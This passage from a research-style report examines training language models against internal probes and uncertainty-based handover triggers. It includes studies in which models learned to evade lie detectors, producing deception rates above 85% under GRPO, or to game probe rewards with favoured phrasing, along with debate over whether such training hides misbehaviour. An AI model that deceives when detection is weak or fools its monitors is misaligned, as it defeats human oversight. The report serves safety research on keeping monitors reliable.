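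Yeung and Ramaswamy computed the reward from a copy of the model, as in RLFR, but they reloaded that copy from the latest version every round, so changes in the activations could also have affected the score. As evidence of such changes, they report that pushing the activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy after this training but not before. This evidence is weak. In a test of about 97 attempts, accuracy was 25% with that push and 17% with a random one, a gap that chance could plausibly produce.

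Two other designs did not collapse. One multiplied the probe's score by the program's, so that a wrong answer could never earn more than 0.1. In the other, the probe selected four of every eight responses for the model to learn from, while the program still supplied the reward. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.8 points higher than with the program alone, but the difference was not significant in the stricter analysis. Both designs need an exact checker, which is rarely available for the tasks where an uncertainty signal is most needed. The collapse has been shown only on this task, with one very small model.

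### Training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training with and without gradients through the probe. Their probes detect toxic language, which is much easier to recognise than a factual error, but they directly measured what happens to a detector after training. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B that had not been trained to avoid toxic replies.

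In the version without gradients, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. DPO used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred example and the one with the highest as the rejected example. All the replies came from the original model, so the probe never scored replies from the model as it was being trained. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz repeated the process with a separate classifier that reads only the text.

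In the version with gradients, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the training penalty. They wanted the model to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic.

They then tested the probes used in training, others they had held back, and new ones trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC: training probes / held-back / new |
|---|---|---|
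| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – / 0.866 / 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 / 0.938 / 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 / 0.994 / 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 / 0.957 / 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 / 0.947 / 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 / 0.943 / 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. DPO with probe scores reduced that share, and the probes used in training remained highly accurate. When training instead used gradients through a single probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after fine-tuning without a penalty. A new probe trained afterward reached 0.973. When training used ten probes, a new probe did no better than the old ones.

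Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty lowers all the scores but mostly keeps their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. They also suggest that DPO preserves detection because the model has to keep distinguishing what the probe distinguishes. They did not test either explanation separately.

These results are too noisy to be conclusive. Each condition had one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the fall from 38% to 35% is a difference of three replies. Training with the probe's gradients may therefore have barely changed the model's behaviour. The surprisingly low AUROC of 0.770 after DPO with the text classifier could also be due to chance, or to having too few toxic replies to train the new probes.

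### Should developers train on internal signals at all?

Some AI safety researchers think developers should keep such signals out of training. Steven Byrnes quotes two of them in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on these signals "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers need the same signals to find out when a model is misbehaving. On this view, a probe can reliably detect misbehaviour only if the model hasn't been trained against it.

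Byrnes agrees that the objection applies to straightforward training of language models, but he sees a possible exception where the reward cannot directly change the representations that the detector reads. His example is the human brain, which in his account updates beliefs and desires separately. Believing that a friend is suffering is unpleasant, but the unpleasantness does not directly change the belief. A language model does not have this separation. Byrnes later added that even this separation would not fully protect the detector, because a deceptive plan that escaped detection by chance would earn reward and become more common.

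Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to accept measures of behaviour but forbid internal ones. Training also tends to find the easiest route to a reward, so a probe can work even if it is possible to fool, as long as learning the desired behaviour is easier than fooling it.

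In the comments on Nanda's essay, critics reply that it is most important to keep in reserve a detector that training has not affected. If a developer trains on internal signals and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, the model may just have become harder to read. One critic adds that AI companies tend to assume a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answers that there are many kinds of internal detector and that damage to one need not spread to the others. He also doubts that current detectors are reliable enough to be the final test of a model.

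Much of this disagreement is about how much training against one detector damages others. In the toxicity study, held-back probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.938 after the model was trained with other probes, which supports Nanda's view. The Countdown result is evidence against it, because a second probe trained on the same solutions would probably have learned to rely on the same phrases and so would not have been an independent check.

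The two sides also disagree about retraining the probe as the model changes. Nanda worries that repeated retraining would push the model towards representations that no probe can read, whereas after training against a fixed probe, a new one would probably still work. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* offers some evidence against this worry. Training against fixed probes worked poorly, but training against continuously updated ones made models more honest and less willing to give harmful answers. New probes could then detect both properties about as well as in the original models. Those models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and longer training could have a different effect.

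### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

The clearest evidence on conditions comes from Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They studied lies, defined as answers that contradict information in the conversation, and used a detector to help label training examples. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie is worth on average

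2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

Lying has a higher expected value than telling the truth only when d, the chance that the detector catches the lie, is below one-third. The detector caught between about 35% and nearly 100% of lies, depending on its threshold, so lying was worse than telling the truth on average. But some lies are harder to detect than others, and a model could still gain by finding a kind that the detector caught less than a third of the time.

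Whether the models became honest or evasive depended on the share of lies the detector caught, how freely the model could explore, and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original, honest model. GRPO allows more exploration because the model learns from its own new responses, and it produced deception rates above 85% under bad conditions. DPO, which trained on a fixed set of responses, stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a high enough detection rate or a strong enough penalty, GRPO also produced honest models. The detector read the original model's activations throughout, so using a fixed copy of the model did not by itself prevent evasion.

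The same factors help explain why RLFR and the Countdown project ended differently. In RLFR, the model could always retract a claim it was uncertain about, so it had an easy, honest way to earn the reward, and the ratings for legibility and relevance limited how much it could gain through odd wording. On Countdown, training with exact rewards had shown that the model could learn to solve more puzzles, but using phrases that the probe scored highly was easier and earned just as much reward. The projects also differ in model size, task and type of probe, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

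The evidence so far suggests that a detector is most likely to stay accurate when giving better answers is the easiest way for the model to improve its score. The detector also has to catch most errors of every kind the model might produce, and training has to keep the model close to the original or include a second check on the reward. Blocking gradients and scoring on a fixed copy of the model reduce the pressure on the model's internal states, but they don't protect against misleading wording. The bad outcomes occurred when the detector relied on something that merely accompanied right answers, or when the model could search widely for errors the detector missed.

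## How can a handover trigger be built on a signal that degrades?

The trigger in the earlier example catches 80% of the errors in 1,000 answers and raises false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. Suppose the questions then change, so that the model gets 400 answers wrong instead of 200 and the trigger catches only half of the errors. The false alarm rate stays at 10%.

| | Familiar questions | New questions |
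|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 200 |
| Missed handovers | 40 | 200 |
| False alarms | 80 | 60 |
| Answers sent to the human | 240 | 260 |
| Unreviewed answers that are wrong | 5% | 27% |

Missed handovers rise fivefold, but the reviewers' workload hardly changes. The trigger sends them 26% of answers instead of 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may even think the trigger has improved, because 77% of the answers they receive are wrong, up from 67%.

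### Why the scores cannot reveal the loss

The system can count how many answers cross the threshold, but that share depends on three unknown quantities:

share handed over = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The trigger hands over a share eh + (1 − e)f of all answers, where e is the error rate, h is the share of errors that the trigger catches, and f is the false alarm rate. On familiar questions, this share is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. It is also 0.24 if the error rate rises to 40%, the trigger catches only 45% of errors, and the false alarm rate stays the same. The reviewers' verdicts don't settle which case applies, because they cover only the 260 answers that the trigger sent and none of the 740 it released.

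*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed. This holds even if the estimate uses the full range of scores or the questions themselves. A method that works under one assumption may fail under another.

One such assumption is label shift, in which only the error rate changes. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) shows how to estimate calibration error in this case without new labels. But an operator who wrongly assumed label shift here would solve 0.26 = 0.8e + 0.1(1 − e), conclude that 23% of answers were wrong, and estimate 46 missed handovers instead of 200.

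### Checking a random sample

The operator can find the missing information by having a person check a random sample of the released answers, regardless of their scores. In a sample of 50, about 3 would be wrong on familiar questions and about 13 or 14 on the new ones. A rule of investigating whenever a sample contains eight or more errors detects this shift about 98% of the time and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of samples from familiar questions.

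The sample also shows how well the trigger is working. If 13 of the 50 answers are wrong, about 192 of the 740 released answers are probably wrong too. The reviewers found 200 errors among the other 260, so the trigger is catching about 200 of 392 errors, or 51%.

This method assumes that the reviewers can recognise errors and that errors are fairly common. If one released answer in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of containing an error, and the operator would need to sample about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance. A new subject that makes up 5% of the traffic would contribute only two or three answers to a sample of 50, so it needs its own sample. The check also happens after the answer is released, which is too late if an agent has already made a payment.

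### Resetting the threshold

With labelled answers from the new subject, the operator can choose a new threshold. How much this helps depends on why the trigger was missing errors. The estimates here again assume that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with equal widths.

If every score on the new subject has dropped by the same amount, the old threshold catches half of the 400 errors and raises only about 10 false alarms. The ranking is intact, so lowering the threshold restores the original rates. The trigger then catches 320 errors and sends 380 answers to the human.

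In the example, however, the false alarm rate stayed at 10% while the share of errors caught fell, so the two curves have moved closer together. A threshold that catches 320 errors now raises about 200 false alarms, and the human has to review more than half of all answers. With new labels, the operator can measure this extra reviewing but can't avoid it. If the signal ranks answers no better than chance, as it did on the specialist medical questions, no threshold is useful.

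The number of labels needed depends on the error rate, because only wrong answers show how many errors a threshold catches. With 100 labelled errors, a threshold meant to catch 80% of errors will usually catch between 72% and 88%. Finding 100 errors takes about 250 labelled answers when 40% are wrong, but 2,000 when 5% are. The labels also go out of date when the questions or the model change again.

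### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, it produces a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose an operator has a calibration set of 99 questions with known answers. Each question gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. The operator sorts the scores and uses the 90th lowest, say 0.85, as the threshold. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the prediction set contains the right option.

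A handover trigger could release an answer only when the set contains a single option. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, so fewer than 90% of the released answers may be right. If 500 of 1,000 questions have single-option sets, the 100 failures that the guarantee permits could all be among them, and 20% of the released answers would be wrong.

The guarantee also requires the calibration and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical behaviour. A new subject can break this condition, and so can a technical change, even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro. They varied the temperature, which controls how much probability is concentrated on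 a model's top options, and quantization, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely.

With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst. These figures come from running the models at a low temperature, where the failures were concentrated. With other combinations of settings, the rate fell only slightly short of the target or exceeded it.

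Temperature has this effect because lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them. A split of 70% and 30% becomes 84% and 16%, so a 20% cutoff now excludes the second option from the set even though the model has learned nothing new. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a safer method, which calibrates under each included setting and keeps the most cautious threshold. This preserves the guarantee for those settings but can produce larger sets.

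### Giving more weight to similar questions

When the subject changes, recent methods give more weight to the calibration questions that most resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. With equal numbers of each, a calibration question rated 75% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and one rated 20% likely gets 0.25. The method adds some extra weight for caution, then sets the threshold at the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

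The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. Lin and colleagues calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 older open models. With the standard method, the sets for every model contained the right option well under 90% of the time on some pairs, and for several models they fell short of 90% on more than half the pairs. Weighting raised the median for every model and made serious shortfalls less common. It also made the sets modestly larger, so a trigger that releases only single-option sets would send more questions to the human.

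Weighting doesn't fully restore the guarantee, because the proven minimum is 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the model's scores behave on similar questions. An operator can't measure that gap without labels. It could be large, since *SHIFT-JEV* found that ranking errors by an input's distance from familiar data performed close to chance.

If the subjects differ too much, a few calibration questions carry nearly all the weight. The paper's bounds imply that once the weights leave the equivalent of fewer than nine questions, the extra weight for caution exceeds 10% of the total. Every set then contains every option, so the trigger hands over every question, which is safe but saves no work.

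*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower case, where the new questions cover the same subjects in different proportions. A classifier estimates the proportions, and the method uses them to set the threshold. The paper also applies this method to error detection, where the threshold should catch a target share of wrong answers. The share caught varied widely between mixtures of subjects with a standard threshold but stayed close to the target with the adaptive one. The guarantee requires the classifier to estimate the proportions correctly on average, and it doesn't cover a subject missing from the calibration set.

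### Adding a second signal

A second uncertainty signal can catch errors that the first misses if the two fail on different answers. Suppose the second signal also catches half of the 400 errors at a 10% false alarm rate, and the system hands over any answer that either signal flags. If the signals are independent, missed handovers fall from 200 to 100, while false alarms rise from 60 to 114. If both signals miss the same errors, missed handovers stay at 200.

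Signals from the same model often overlap, because a firmly held false belief affects the token probabilities, the repeated answers and the stated confidence. Combining signals can still help. In *SHIFT-JEV*, adding two simple features to a score made it exceed its error limit less often.

Giving each check a narrower task can also help. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a set of prompts that each ask a model to check one aspect of a proof. Together, they raised the balanced accuracy of open models (the average of their accuracy on valid proofs and their accuracy on invalid ones) by up to 9.1%. The prompts were tuned on one model but also worked on the others.

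### Asking a different model

Models share many of their errors, although a different model seems more likely to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

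In the example, the trigger released 200 wrong answers. If a second model also got all of those questions wrong and matched the first model's answer 60% of the time, it would give the same wrong answer to about 120 of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the second model would match 174 of the 200 wrong answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%.

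Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in models that judge which of two responses is better. They summarise a group of n judges by the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of statistical information:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. These are some of their results on 400 pairs of responses:

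| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading commercial models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Two of the strong judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each were wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs, they would share about 49 errors, compared with about 6 if they were independent. Adding weaker models brought in more independent information, but the vote of the three strong models alone was still more accurate. An operator therefore can't choose judges only for their diversity. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure both accuracy and shared errors.

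A model from another company can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge, from different companies. Replacing a judge with a team of models raised accuracy by 10 points when the team's errors overlapped least with the judge's and by 3 points when they overlapped most. The low overlap came from pairing a model that was reluctant to decide with a decisive one. The comparison covered only six teams.

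The correlation between models' errors can also overstate how much they share the same weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. But good forecasters all make similar errors on an event that nobody could foresee, so part of that correlation is unavoidable.

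Second opinions have worked best in subjects where wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. A panel of four models from different developers, each of which had written one solution of its own, chose the right answer 56.7% of the time. On difficult science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points.

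Liu also found that all the models gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the science questions and 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions, but never on the competition problems. A trigger that releases only unanimous answers would miss all of those errors. The 14% may overstate the rate for a well-run system, because the panel's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 46%, whereas Tao and colleagues measured 88% for one of those models in reasoning mode.

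Software experiments show a similar partial benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

### Checking against the world

Tests, tools and sources can expose an error that every model shares, because they check the answer independently of the models. A calculator will show that a sum is wrong however confident the model is. For factual claims, a web-searching model as accurate as the one Obeso and colleagues used would catch about 162 of the 200 errors that the trigger released, but would also wrongly flag about 86 of the 540 correct answers.

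These checks are more expensive than reading a score. In Goodfire's experiment, web search would have cost about 90 times as much as probes, so an operator may have to reserve it for the answers that matter most. A check also works only if the test covers the error or the source is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that any number of models can approve a program that meets a wrong specification.

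### What aircraft do when their sensors disagree

Aircraft designers faced a related problem. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers need to know the airspeed, so designers had to specify what happens when the sensors disagree. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes how the Airbus A330 handles such disagreements.

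Three probes measure air pressure for three separate airspeed calculations. The flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining two. With readings of 275, 273 and 150 knots, they would use 274. If those two then disagree too much, the computers reject both and switch from "normal law" to a simpler set of control rules called "alternate law".

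Normal law prevents the aircraft from stalling (losing lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle), even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law doesn't prevent a stall, though the aircraft still warns of one. The switch from normal to alternate law is a handover trigger because it makes the pilots responsible for preventing stalls, which the computers had been doing.

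A vote among sensors has the same weakness as a vote among models. If ice blocks two probes in the same way, the computers could reject the only correct speed. The A330 therefore also switches to alternate law if the chosen speed drops by more than 30 knots in one second. This check compares the reading with what an airliner can physically do in normal flight, so it doesn't require the sensors to disagree.

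### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers detected the inconsistency, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law. The handover trigger worked even though several sensors failed at nearly the same time.

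The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. During that time, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. It left its safe flying range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing everyone on board.

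According to the BEA, the pilots probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. No message on their displays clearly identified the disagreement between the sensors. They had not practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned about a minute and a half later. The safety model assumed that a crew would stabilise the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but these pilots did neither.

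False alarms may have contributed. The stall warning had sounded briefly twice before, and the BEA lists this among the possible reasons why the pilots disregarded the later warning. The designers had also made the warning stop when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false alarms, so it stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

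A handover system for a language model could repeat these faults. It should treat a missing or invalid uncertainty score as a reason for concern, not as evidence that the answer is safe. The person taking over also needs to know what caused the handover and what the system has already done. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested sometimes left out this information.

The comparison does not hold when a model judges itself. The A330 has three separate probes that measure the same physical quantity, so a fault in one usually shows up as a disagreement. A model's token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence all come from the same network, so a false belief can make them agree. The probes also work again once the ice melts, but a model's false belief stays until someone changes the model or gives it better information. Post-training can teach a model to sound confident, whereas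 probes are not trained to give readings that pilots like. An agent's confidence score may become useful only near the end of the task, when a handover can no longer prevent harm.

### How people respond to uncertainty signals

A trigger reduces errors only if the person who receives a doubtful answer checks it properly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

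| What participants saw | Effect compared with no uncertainty information |
|---|---|
| One score for the answer | Less confidence in their own answers, but no more agreement with the AI |
| A score for each step | The same, and fewer searches and visits to sources |
| Shading on uncertain words | More agreement with the AI |

None of the displays reliably made participants more accurate. Shading may have increased agreement because the unshaded words looked trustworthy, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. The three displays also used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone. Still, the lower number of searches should concern designers, because detailed scores seem to have replaced some of the checking they were meant to encourage.

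People react to some signs of unreliability. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that participants relied less on inconsistent answers than on consistent ones, though they still relied on the inconsistent ones 62% of the time. A video that presented language models as machines reduced this reliance further. But people can't use inconsistency to detect an error that the model makes consistently.

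There is little evidence on how people use these signals. Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 uncertainty methods and found few studies with human participants. They also argue that the usual measures have little connection to whether a signal helps people make decisions. None of the 22 common benchmarks they examined involved a decision with serious consequences.

False alarms become a larger share of the reviewers' work as the model improves. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the original trigger sends 8 errors and 99 correct answers to the human. A reviewer who approved all 107 without reading them would be right 93% of the time, so it would be hard to tell from overall accuracy that the reviewer had stopped checking.

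An operator can test for this by occasionally giving reviewers answers already known to be right or wrong, in roughly the same proportions as in real handovers. The share of these cases that reviewers leave wrong is r in the earlier threshold formula, 1 − r − c/L. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 95% confidence if reviewers catch every error, but 75% if they leave 20% of cases wrong.
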